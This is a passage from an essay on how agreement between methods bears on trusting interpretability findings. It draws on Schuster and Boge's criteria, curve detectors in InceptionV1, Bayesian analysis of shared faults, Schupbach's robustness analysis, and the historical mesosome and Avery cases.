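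Universality is evidence for a different claim from the one the researcher is testing, which is that this network has a direction for legal text. This network may have one even if no other does. Finding a similar feature elsewhere makes her claim somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that training on human text tends to produce such features. Lee and colleagues report some evidence that autoencoders find common concepts in different models. But if she trained both autoencoders on activations from the same documents, the similarity might come from the documents. Even untrained networks can yield features that look meaningful.

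### Agreeing on the same thing and differing on different things

Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees always agree. Someone who checked them only in a room at 20 degrees would think they worked, but would find the fault by putting one in the fridge.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built this check into a method for evaluating psychological tests. Suppose researchers want to measure honesty and sociability, each by questionnaire and by asking acquaintances. The two measures of honesty should agree (convergent validity) and should differ from the measures of sociability (discriminant validity). If all the questionnaire scores rise and fall together, whatever trait they are meant to measure, they probably reflect a habit of answering questionnaires, such as giving flattering answers. Wimsatt reports that Campbell and Fiske found that very few of the properties social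 scientists measure pass both tests well.

For the legal-text feature, the obvious second property is "formal prose". The researcher trains a probe for each, takes the autoencoder features with those two labels, and calculates how strongly each probe's output correlates with each feature's activity. Here are some invented results:

| | Feature labelled "legal text" | Feature labelled "formal prose" |
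|---|---|---|
| Probe for legal text | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Probe for formal prose | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The full table shows that the legal probe matches the wrong feature almost as well as the right one, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.75. If she had looked only at legal text, she would have seen the 0.75 and missed the problem. Some overlap is natural because legal text is usually formal, but the two correlations are so close that she has little reason to prefer one label to the other. She should also compare the two probes with each other. If their outputs correlate at 0.9, both may be picking up something like sentence length.

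### Schuster and Boge's criteria

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, turn similar ideas into formal criteria for explainable AI, which tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. Their main examples are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered, and SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a decision. They intend the criteria to cover other methods too.

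Explanatory robustness (ER) is agreement between methods, while explanation method robustness (EMR) concerns how a single method behaves across cases. A case z is an input together with the network's output. A(z) and B(z) are two methods' explanations of z, and φ converts B's explanation into the same format as A's. The distance between two explanations is d, and the distance between two cases is d′. The thresholds ε and γ depend on the context.

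| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | Two methods explain the same case in nearly the same way | d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε₁ |
| ER-2 | If two cases are very different, one method's explanation of the first is far from the other method's explanation of the second | d′(z, z′) > γ₁ ⇒ d(A(z), φ(B(z′))) > ε₂ |
| EMR-1 | One method explains similar cases similarly | d′(z, z′) < γ₂ ⇒ d(A(z), A(z′)) < ε₃ |
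| EMR-2 | One method explains very different cases differently | d′(z, z′) > γ₃ ⇒ d(A(z), A(z′)) > ε₄ |

For explanations of whole models, two models f and f′ replace the cases, and a measure D of how much the models differ replaces d′. For example, ER-1 becomes d(A(f), φ(B(f))) < ε. The methods must also have the same goal, so it makes no sense to compare a SHAP explanation of an entire model with a LIME explanation of one decision.

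Sometimes very different cases deserve the same explanation. A network might classify both a lease and a will as legal because of the word "hereby". Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version of ER-2:

Pr[ d(A(z), φ(B(z′))) < Δ | d′(z, z′) > γ₁ ] < λ

This means when two cases are very different, the probability that their explanations nearly match must be small. EMR-2 has the same weaker form, with A(z′) in place of φ(B(z′)).

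In an invented example, a classifier sorts passages into legal and other. Method A divides the credit for each decision among legal terms, formal style and sentence length. Method B distributes 20 points among the same three features, so φ divides its scores by 20 to convert them to shares. The distance between two explanations is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Two explanations count as similar if the distance is below 0.2 and as different if it is above 0.5.

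| Passage | Method A | Method B, converted |
|---|---|---|
| A lease | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| The same lease with another tenant's name | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| A recipe | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

The methods are only 0.10 apart on every passage. They are also stable, since changing the tenant's name changes A's explanation by 0.04 and leaves B's unchanged. But A's explanation of the lease is identical to B's explanation of the recipe, and A's explanations of the lease and the recipe are only 0.10 apart. According to both methods, the network relied mainly on legal terms, even in a recipe that has none. If A had given 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 for the recipe and B had given 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, all four conditions would hold.

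Schuster and Boge require two kinds of robustness, consistency within each method and agreement between methods. Several methods may agree on a wrong explanation, and nobody would notice without known correct explanations to check against. A researcher should therefore test each method separately before comparing them. Methods that each behave consistently may still contradict one another, and then none of their explanations deserves trust. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

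The two kinds overlap more than this suggests. Suppose A's and B's explanations of the same case are always within 0.2 of each other, and A's explanation of one case is always more than 0.5 from B's explanation of a very different case. Then A's own explanations of very different cases must be more than 0.3 apart. Formally, testing a single method mostly adds the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. It also helps to locate a fault and takes less work.

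That demand can go wrong when it applies to whole models. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the distance between models mainly by their outputs, perhaps with some attention to architecture. Two networks with the same architecture could add numbers equally well, one by carrying and the other by a Fourier method. Correct accounts of their internals would differ, and under this criterion the difference would count against the method that produced them. To measure the distance properly, a researcher would already have to know how the networks work.

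A useless explanation can also meet all four conditions for single cases. Two methods that ignore the network and list the most unusual words in each passage would agree with each other, give nearly the same list when the tenant's name changes, and distinguish leases from recipes. Only the whole-model versions of the conditions would expose these methods, because the methods would explain every network in the same way.

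Schuster and Boge say that existing studies show only that failing the criteria makes explanations less trustworthy. Experiments on systems where the correct explanation is known can test whether explanations that pass the criteria tend to be correct.

### Curve detectors

The claim that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detect curves is one of the best-supported claims about individual neurons. Each of these neurons is supposed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments for the claim in *Zoom In*. Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020) study the neurons in more detail in *Curve Detectors* and note that they appear in several vision models.

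| Evidence | Finding | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Software that adjusts an image to activate the neuron as much as possible produces curves | Robustness, with the tests on ready-made images |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly activate the neuron contain curves at the expected orientation | Stability, with the other tests on ready-made images |
| Synthetic images | The neuron responds to drawn curves and only weakly to straight lines | Stability |
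| Rotation | As a photograph turns, the neuron falls silent and the one for the next orientation takes over | Stability |
| Incoming weights | The connections from earlier neurons form a recognisable curve-detecting algorithm | Robustness |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and similar shapes | Robustness |
| Hand-built neurons | Neurons with weights that people chose by hand respond much like the originals | Robustness, with the synthetic images |
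| Other networks | Similar neurons appear in other vision models | Universality |

Independent replication is missing from the list, since Cammarata, Goh and Carter are authors of both papers.

Tests with photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs all use the same method, in which a researcher shows the neuron images and records how strongly it responds. Using different images still helps, because curves in photographs come attached to objects such as wheels and faces. A neuron that responds to wheels might therefore pass as a curve detector, whereas a drawing can contain only a curve. Researchers can also vary the drawing's radius and angle by exact amounts and plot a tuning curve, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes as a standard method in neuroscience. However, all three tests would miss a second function that appears only on untested images. *Curve Detectors* argues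 that there is no such function, mainly because photographs that activate the neurons weakly tend to show edges and angles, which are similar to curves.

Feature visualization is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations were unrelated to their behaviour on ordinary images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020) reports that people predicted a network's activations better from photographs than from synthetic visualizations.

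This affects the evidence from weights as well. A strong connection from one neuron to another is hard to interpret without knowing what the first neuron does. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* uses feature visualizations to represent the neurons it discusses. If the visualizations were misleading, a researcher might misread both the curve detectors and the neurons that feed them, and the two mistakes could be consistent with each other.

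The hand-built neurons partly guard against this. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set weights by hand to implement the algorithm they thought they had found, and the resulting neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. A badly misread algorithm would probably not have produced this result. But the comparison used drawn curves, so like the other tests, it would miss anything different the natural neurons did on photographs.

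One method, Network Dissection, gives conflicting results. It labels neurons automatically by comparing their activity with concepts that people have marked in a set of images. *A guided tour* notes that it gives some apparent curve detectors other labels, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Wimsatt's fourth step, explaining the failure, is fairly easy here. The tool can only choose from a list of concepts, mostly things like objects, materials and textures, so it labels a curve detector with one that contains curves.

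The best support for curve detectors therefore comes from combining the drawn curves with the incoming weights. Drawn curves show what the neuron does without anyone having to interpret its neighbours, and the weights could reveal a second cause of activity that no test image had triggered. It would be hard to get equally good evidence for a "legal text" feature, because legal style can't be varied on its own the way a curve's radius can. Making a contract read slightly less like legal text would also change its vocabulary, tone and sentence length.

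## Independence and the weight of agreement

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature represents legal text, and then three methods agree that it does. Their agreement might raise her confidence to 94%, or only to 54%, depending on how the methods' mistakes are related. Philosophers mean two different things when they call lines of evidence independent, and only one of them lets her calculate how confident she should be.

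### Two meanings of independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call lines of evidence ontically independent when they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking's microscopes are an example, because electron transmission and fluorescence are unrelated processes. Any two methods share some background, and Stegenga and Menon think a shared theory does no harm if it is practically certain, as wave optics is. A shared assumption matters when it might be false. A probe and a sparse autoencoder can both safely rely on the recorded activations, which are exact, but they also share the much less certain assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction.

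Conditional independence is a matter of probabilities. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this feature represents legal text", and let E₁ and E₂ be two results that support it. Pr(E₁ | H) is the probability of getting E₁ if H is true, and Pr(E₁ | ¬H) is the probability of getting it if H is false. Stegenga and Menon call E₁ and E₂ conditionally independent if four conditions hold:

1. Pr(H | E₁) > Pr(H)
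2. Pr(H | E₂) > Pr(H)
3. Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)
4. Pr(E₁ & E₂ | ¬H) = Pr(E₁ | ¬H) × Pr(E₂ | ¬H)

Conditions 1 and 2 mean that each result supports the hypothesis by itself. Conditions 3 and 4 mean that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. Shared mistakes violate condition 4, which requires that when the label "legal text" is wrong, the second method is no more likely to support it if the first one does.

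Two methods can agree very often and still meet these conditions. Stegenga and Menon mention the philosopher Branden Fitelson's example of a newspaper and a radio station reporting on the same baseball game. If the newspaper says the home team won, the radio station probably will too, because both are usually right. But if we already know who won, the newspaper's report doesn't help us predict the radio station's. Good methods should agree often, so the worry is that they agree more often than the truth can explain.

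### Why likelihood ratios multiply

The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

LR₁ = Pr(E₁ | H) / Pr(E₁ | ¬H)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after the result as Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E₁). The formula for ¬H is the same with ¬H in place of H. Dividing one formula by the other cancels Pr(E₁) and leaves

Pr(H | E₁) / Pr(¬H | E₁) = LR₁ × Pr(H) / Pr(¬H)

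In other words, the odds after the result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Condition 1 amounts to saying that LR₁ is greater than 1. For the two results together, condition 3 splits the top of the ratio into a product and condition 4 splits the bottom:

LR₁₂ = [Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)] / [Pr(E₁ | ¬H) × Pr(E₂ | ¬H)] = LR₁ × LR₂

Both ratios are greater than 1, so their product is greater than either of them, and two agreeing results support the hypothesis more than either does alone.

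Agreement can be strong evidence even when the methods are mediocre. Suppose each method endorses a true explanation with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the explanation starts with a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, one endorsement makes the odds even. Three conditionally independent endorsements have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

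Stegenga and Menon conclude that the derivation guarantees only that two results give more support than one. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the pair has a ratio of 1.21, which raises a probability of 50% to just under 55%. The derivation does not guarantee what they call a "special epistemic oomph", the support that many philosophers expect from agreement and that would be enough to justify believing that atoms or cell structures are real. Stegenga and Menon also doubt that scientists usually know enough to say that the four conditions hold. To check condition 4 directly, a researcher would have to count how often her methods endorsed the same explanations from a set she knew to be false.

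### Clues that work against each other

Ontic independence is not enough to make likelihood ratios multiply. Stegenga and Menon show this with a murder investigation in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, and both must be the murderer's. The tools for analysing hair and blood have no important assumptions in common. The suspects look like this:

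| | Suspects from La Jolla | Suspects from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Blond hair has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so it raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. Type A blood does the same. But the two clues together lower the probability to one third, because only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, which gives a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying the separate ratios would have given a probability of about 0.69. The clues combine this way because every blond suspect outside La Jolla has type A blood, while most of those in La Jolla don't.

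Stegenga and Menon describe another case, in which a nurse reports that a patient is receiving drug X and a machine reports that he is receiving drug Y. Each drug alone improves his chances, but together they form a lethal toxin. Someone could object that the reports are not ontically independent after all, because the drugs interact. Stegenga and Menon answer that this objection makes ontic independence depend on the hypothesis, which turns it into something like conditional independence.

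They admit that the cases are contrived and don't claim that such evidence is common, but something similar could easily happen with labels. Suppose one method shows that a feature is active on the word "court", and another shows that it is active on "serve". Either result alone makes a legal feature more likely, since lawyers serve papers, but together they suggest that the feature is about tennis.

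### A fault that every method shares

A more common problem is that several methods fail for the same reason, as when biologists saw mesosomes with several techniques that all depended on one way of preparing the bacteria. In the earlier example, the methods endorse true explanations with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2. Suppose that when the explanation is false, there is also a 0.1 chance that a shared fault leads every method to endorse it, and that otherwise the methods err independently as before.

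If the explanation is true, all three endorse it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If it is false, all three endorse it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.1072. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.8 instead of 64, and the probability rises from 20% only to about 54%. Here is what happens as more methods join in:

| Methods, all endorsing | Ratio if independent | Probability if independent | Ratio with the shared fault | Probability with the shared fault |
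|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 2.9 | 42% |
| 2 | 16 | 80% | 4.7 | 54% |
| 3 | 64 | 94% | 4.8 | 54% |
| 4 | 256 | 98% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.6% | 3.3 | 45% |
| 10 | about 1 million | over 99.99% | 1.1 | 21% |

The ratio cannot exceed 10, however many methods there are and however good they are at recognising true explanations. Its numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its denominator is at least 0.1, the chance of the shared fault. If the researcher starts with a probability of 20%, even a ratio of 10 would raise it only to 71%. To reach 95% she would need a ratio of 76, so the chance of a shared fault would have to be below about 1.3%.

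More surprisingly, the fourth method's agreement lowers the probability that the explanation is true. If three methods have supported a false explanation, a shared fault is almost certainly the reason, because three separate errors are rare. The fourth method would then support the false explanation about 95% of the time, but it would support a true one only 80% of the time. Its support is therefore weak evidence against the explanation.

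Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, describe the same effect with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from potters who added the element deliberately, and the test finds it in 90% of those, whether they are British or Italian. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests. Further positive tests mostly raise the probability that it is a pot with the element added, for which the result doesn't depend on origin. After twenty positive tests in a row, the probability that the pot is British is about 62%, and it keeps falling towards the original 50% with further positive tests.

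Police line-ups can fail like this if, for example, the suspect is the only person who fits the description. Gunn and colleagues took eyewitness error rates from an experiment and assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased enough for 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They use this to make sense of a rule in ancient Jewish law that the Sanhedrin had to acquit a defendant if all its judges, 23 in an ordinary capital case, found him guilty.

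The invented example has the same feature. Suppose five methods test the legal-text label and one rejects it. The shared fault would have made all five endorse the label, so it can't explain the four endorsements. Four endorsements out of five have a ratio of about 71 and raise the probability that the label is true to about 95%, compared with 45% for a unanimous five. This depends on the fault affecting either every method or none. One rejection wouldn't rule out a fault that affected most methods but not all, and Gunn and colleagues describe their two-level model as a simplification. They also note that if the test keeps a little accuracy on doctored pots, the probability dips and then climbs again once there are enough tests.

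Their last example shows what to do about a shared fault. Computers use a randomised test to check whether a large number is prime. The test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so running it 64 times should reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But the program sits in the computer's memory, where a single flipped bit could make it accept every number it checks. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which makes the real risk more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical one. Running the test more times doesn't reduce the chance of a flipped bit, but error-correcting memory does.

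No one knows what figure should replace 0.1 for a given set of interpretability methods. For explainer models, one way to estimate it is to count how often two of them give the same wrong answer.

### Asking one method twice

Although shared faults are harmful, philosophers dispute the claim that evidence from independent sources is always better. A version of this claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, says that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that the thesis is false. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) sets out their argument and criticises it.

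In their model, a reliable source always gives the correct answer, and an unreliable one says yes with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. Let r be the chance that a source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source says yes. A researcher can get two yeses from separate sources, or from one source that she consults twice. The likelihood ratios are

Separate sources: [(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))]²

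One source twice: (r + a²(1 − r)) / (a²(1 − r))

If r and a are both 0.2, two yeses from separate sources give a ratio of about 5.1 and two from the same source give 7.25, so a second yes from the same source is stronger evidence. This happens whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. An unreliable source with a = 0.2 would give two yeses only 4% of the time, so two yeses make it more likely that the source is reliable and therefore that its answer is right.

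Claveau replies that unreliable sources in science rarely answer at random. If an economist computes a correlation twice from the same data, she gets the same number whether or not it means anything. In 2011, the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, and physicists suspected an unknown fault. Repeating the measurement with identical equipment would not have reassured them, because the fault would have been there the second time too. (The official explanation turned out to be a defect in the detector.)

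So Claveau changes the model to make an unreliable source systematically biased, meaning it either always answers yes or always answers no. A second yes from the same source then leaves the ratio at 2.25, the value for a single yes. Two yeses from separate sources still give 5.1. In this version, full independence always gives stronger support than full dependence.

Exceptions reappear when sources are partly independent, but they are rare and small. They arise only if the researcher initially gives each source at most an 18% chance of being reliable. Suppose she gives each a 5% chance and expects an unreliable one to give a yes 90% of the time. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1.058. In Claveau's model, two yeses from nearly dependent sources have a ratio of 1.052, so the second yes slightly weakens the case. Philosophers still dispute how to measure partial independence, and whether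 such exceptions are real depends on the measure.

Explainer models can behave like either kind of unreliable source. Suppose a researcher feeds the same activations five times to an activation verbalizer that chooses its words partly at random, and it answers "legal text" every time. If it were only guessing, its answers would probably vary, so the repetition is some evidence that it isn't. But it may answer "legal text" for all formal prose. It would then give the same five answers for a sermon, so the repetition would be no evidence that the text is legal rather than some other kind of formal prose.

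### Agreement in detail

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they choose among many answers, only a few of which are right, than when they answer only yes or no. Two methods that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree, but with many wrong answers available, they can make different mistakes.

Suppose two methods each choose one label from a list of N, all equally likely to be correct at the start. Each independently picks the right label with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. They agree on the right label with probability 0.64. Both are wrong with probability 0.04, in which case they pick the same wrong label one time in N − 1. The odds that a label they agree on is correct are therefore 16 × (N − 1) to 1. That is 16 to 1, or 94%, for a list of two labels and 1,600 to 1 for a list of 101.

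This is why the exact arrangement of Skaer's dots was such good evidence. It also suggests comparing methods on something more detailed than a label. Two methods have far more opportunities to disagree when each predicts a feature's activity on a thousand tokens than when each gives only a label such as "legal text".

However, the calculation assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the list, and in practice they usually cluster. If each method gives the label "formal prose" in 90% of the cases where it is wrong, then two wrong methods match at least 81% of the time, however long the list is. The odds then drop from 1,600 to 1 to less than 20 to 1, even though neither method has influenced the other and their errors are independent once we know the right label.

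*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with generative AI, because the range of answers a system effectively gives is much smaller than the range it could give in principle. It measures the gap as log(N / k), where N is the number of possible answers and k is the effective number. An explainer model could write billions of different ten-word labels, but if it sees forty snippets from contracts, it is likely to write only a few of them. When two explainers both produce "legal and contractual language", the N in the calculation above should be the number of those likely labels, which might be five or ten.

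A fault shared by both methods can give them the same wrong label, down to its details. If the chance of this is 0.1, the odds that their agreed label is right stay below 5.76 to 1, a probability of about 85%, however many labels the list contains.

### Low starting probabilities

The 20% prior probability used so far for the legal-text label is generous. A hypothesis that starts out improbable enough can remain improbable after several methods agree on it.

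*On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) discusses this problem in the no-miracles argument, which is related to Hacking's argument but defends science as a whole. Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument ignores how probable the theories were to begin with. Suppose a medical test is right 95% of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. If one person in a thousand has the disease, someone who tests positive has less than a 2% chance of having it, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

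Dyck also describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a taxi in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says that the taxi was blue, and tests show that she identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. Only 15% of the city's taxis are blue, so the chance that the taxi was blue is about 41%, but most people say 80%. The witness has a likelihood ratio of 4, as does one of the interpretability methods above.

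The starting probability is especially low when a researcher searches for a feature. Suppose that exactly one of an autoencoder's 4,096 features represents legal text, and that a researcher runs three independent tests on all of them. Each test passes the right feature with probability 0.8 and any other feature with probability 0.2. The right feature has about an even chance of passing all three tests, but about 33 wrong ones will also pass. A feature that passes all three therefore has only about a 1.5% chance of being the right one. It would have to pass six tests to have an even chance, and eight to reach 94%.

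Defenders of the no-miracles argument reply that scientists don't choose theories at random, so the relevant starting probability is the one for theories that scientists select for testing. That is reasonable. Similarly, a researcher who examines a feature because its strongest examples are all leases isn't choosing at random. But, as Dyck says, this probability is also unknown.

Dyck cites a result by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that offers a way around this. If theories succeed overall more than twice as often as false theories do, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false. The same proof applies to machine explanations. If a team's methods agree on 10% of the explanations it tests, and would agree on fewer than 5% of false ones, then an explanation on which they agree is probably true. The team can measure the 10% itself, as long as it counts every explanation it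 tested, not only the ones it published. Dyck makes the same point about science, where people remember the theories that succeeded. The 5% is much harder to establish, since it again requires explanations the team knows are false.

### Choosing the next method

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that conditional independence is a poor guide to which further experiment would be most informative, because some of the best examples of robustness in science don't have it.

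His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water, and guessed that the movement was peculiar to that pollen. He then found the same movement in pollen from other plants, and later in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Perrin later cited these experiments as evidence that the movement comes from inside the liquid.

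These experiments violate condition 4. If Perrin's hypothesis is false, the movement might come from a vital force in living things. In that case, seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that another kind will. The experiments were also very similar, often differing only in what Brown put in the water, yet scientists regarded them as varied in just the right way. Schupbach argues that this is because each new experiment ruled out a rival explanation of the earlier results. The other pollens ruled out a cause peculiar to *Clarkia*, and the Sphinx ruled out a vital force.

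He makes this precise as follows. Let E be the agreement so far, H the favoured explanation of it, and H′ a rival that also explains it and cannot be true if H is. Let C be every other possibility. The researcher runs a test whose positive result, R, is almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. If R occurs, the probability of H rises by a factor of approximately

[Pr(H)Pr(E | H) + Pr(H′)Pr(E | H′) + Pr(C)Pr(E | C)] / [Pr(H)Pr(E | H) + Pr(C)Pr(E & R | C)]

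The rival's term appears in the numerator but not the denominator, so the researcher gains most by eliminating a rival that was initially plausible and explained the earlier agreement well.

The researcher whose probe and autoencoder feature matched was about 40% confident in "legal text", with "formal prose" and "long sentences" still possible. Another match of the same kind would not change her confidence. Suppose instead that she runs the feature on the slangy text messages about a tenancy dispute, and estimates a 90% chance that it activates if it represents legal text and a 5% chance otherwise. If it activates, the probability of "legal text" rises to about 92%, without any new tool. The drawings of curves provided the same kind of evidence for curve detectors.

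Rival explanations of an agreement can both be true. A probe and an autoencoder might match because the network really has the direction, because the researcher trained both on the same documents, or for both reasons. Schupbach counts explanations as rivals if accepting one leaves nothing for the other to explain. He thinks eliminating such a rival usually also supports the favoured explanation, because the agreement was weak evidence for it while the rival could account for the agreement.

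Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that probabilistic independence doesn't provide everything people expect from agreement, but they maintain that evidence meeting all four conditions always adds some support. The two views fit together fairly well, because a shared fault is a rival explanation of the agreement. After three endorsements, the researcher with the 0.1 chance of a shared fault is 54% confident in the explanation. A fourth endorsement from a method that could share the fault lowers her confidence to 50%, while one from an equally accurate method that can't have the fault raises it to 83%.

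Schupbach means his account to cover agreement among mathematical models as well as experiments, and Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines its limits for models. The term C, which includes every fault that nobody has thought of, causes difficulty for experiments too. Brown could try minerals because he had already thought of vital forces. A new result reduces C only to the extent that the result would be surprising if an unknown fault were responsible for the agreement, and a researcher can't calculate that without some idea of what the faults are.

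## Different methods that rest on the same assumption

In 1960 the microbiologist Philip Fitz-James described a pouch of membrane inside *Bacillus* cells and named it the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon report that he preserved the bacteria with several fixation techniques, looked at them under electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see the pouches in living bacteria with a special stain. He argued that this agreement showed mesosomes were real. Other biologists found them in more species, purified what they took to be mesosomes, and spent years trying to work out what they did. One theory was that they were the bacterial version of mitochondria, and another was that they tied the cell's DNA to its membrane and separated the copies by dividing in two.

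By the mid-1980s most microbiologists had decided that mesosomes didn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains that what looked like an organelle was membrane damage from the chemicals used to preserve cells. Microscopists needed these chemicals, usually osmium tetroxide at the time, because an electron microscope needs a vacuum. The agreement among techniques was pseudo-robust in Wimsatt's sense, because they looked different but all depended on chemical preservation.

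The two accounts don't quite fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only electron microscopes could show mesosomes, because bacteria are too small for light microscopy, and that nobody ever isolated one. If Fitz-James did see them in living cells, the fixative can't explain everything he saw. The simplest reading is that he was mistaken about the living cells and that the purified material was something else, such as membrane fragments. Some of the agreement would then have come from people finding what they expected, a second thing the techniques had in common.

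### What overturned the mesosome

Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls how he came to doubt mesosomes in the late 1960s. He was using a new technique called freeze-fracture, which needs no chemical fixation. A microscopist freezes a cell, cracks it open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. His frozen cells had no mesosomes, but mesosomes appeared when he fixed cells of the same species with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

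The fixed cells make this convincing. If he had looked only at unfixed cells, someone could have said that freezing destroys mesosomes. But mesosomes survived freezing in the fixed cells, so the fixative had probably produced them. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, and he ended his 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed" in interpreting fixed material.

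Philosophers disagree over what this episode shows about agreement among methods. In *Defending Robustness*, Culp (1994) summarises the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's case against relying on such agreement, or robustness. For about 15 years, microscopists took pictures from a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes, and they were wrong. Rasmussen concludes that robustness fails as a test of what is real, and that microscopists didn't use it to choose between conflicting observations anyway. Culp replies that, on a fuller reading of the research, the more robust body of data was eventually against the mesosome, and microscopists were right to follow it.

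The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this defence. Some findings supported mesosomes and others didn't, so applying Culp's rule requires judging which set of findings was more robust, and nobody has produced a measure of robustness.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's reading and argues that microbiologists used what he calls reliable process reasoning. They believed the electron microscope pictures while they had reason to think the process behind them was reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that fixation itself produced mesosomes. On this view, their conclusion did not depend on how many methods agreed. The philosopher Marcel Weber says that microbiologists showed that one thing causes another, as experimenters do all the time.

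Hudson later turned this into a general attack on robustness in his book *Seeing Things*. Stegenga's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to Hudson's advice that scientists should use their most reliable method and ignore the rest. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug cuts the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind find that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor would be wrong to ignore the ten studies.

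Hudson and Weber seem to be right about the decisive evidence. The structure everyone had agreed on disappeared when the fixative was left out, whereas another technique that used fixed cells would only have added one more agreement. But to do this, Nanninga needed a technique that worked without the fixative, and he had to suspect the fixative rather than the stain, the slicing or the resin. Different methods are still worth having, because they let a researcher remove a step that everyone else relies on.

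*Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were common in bacteria treated with the toxin diaphorin and inconspicuous in untreated ones. Other antibacterial agents often have the same effect, probably because they alter the membrane. So an artifact of preparation can differ consistently between specimens. A researcher who tested whether their methods could distinguish treated cells from untreated ones would have found that they could, and might have taken this as further evidence that mesosomes were real organelles.

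### Avery's six tests

Methods can share a doubtful step and still be right. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty were trying to identify the substance that turns one type of pneumococcus into another. Injecting a mouse with harmless live bacteria and dead virulent ones makes the live ones virulent, and the change is apparently hereditary. Most biologists assumed that the substance was a protein, because proteins vary a great deal and they thought DNA was a repetitive structural molecule.

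Stegenga and Menon list six kinds of evidence that the substance transforming the bacteria was DNA. Its chemical composition, absorption of ultraviolet light, movement in an electric field and molecular weight all looked like DNA's. Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.

Critics replied that the sample was probably impure. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and that protein might be causing the effect. All six tests analysed material from the same purification process, so they all had this weakness.

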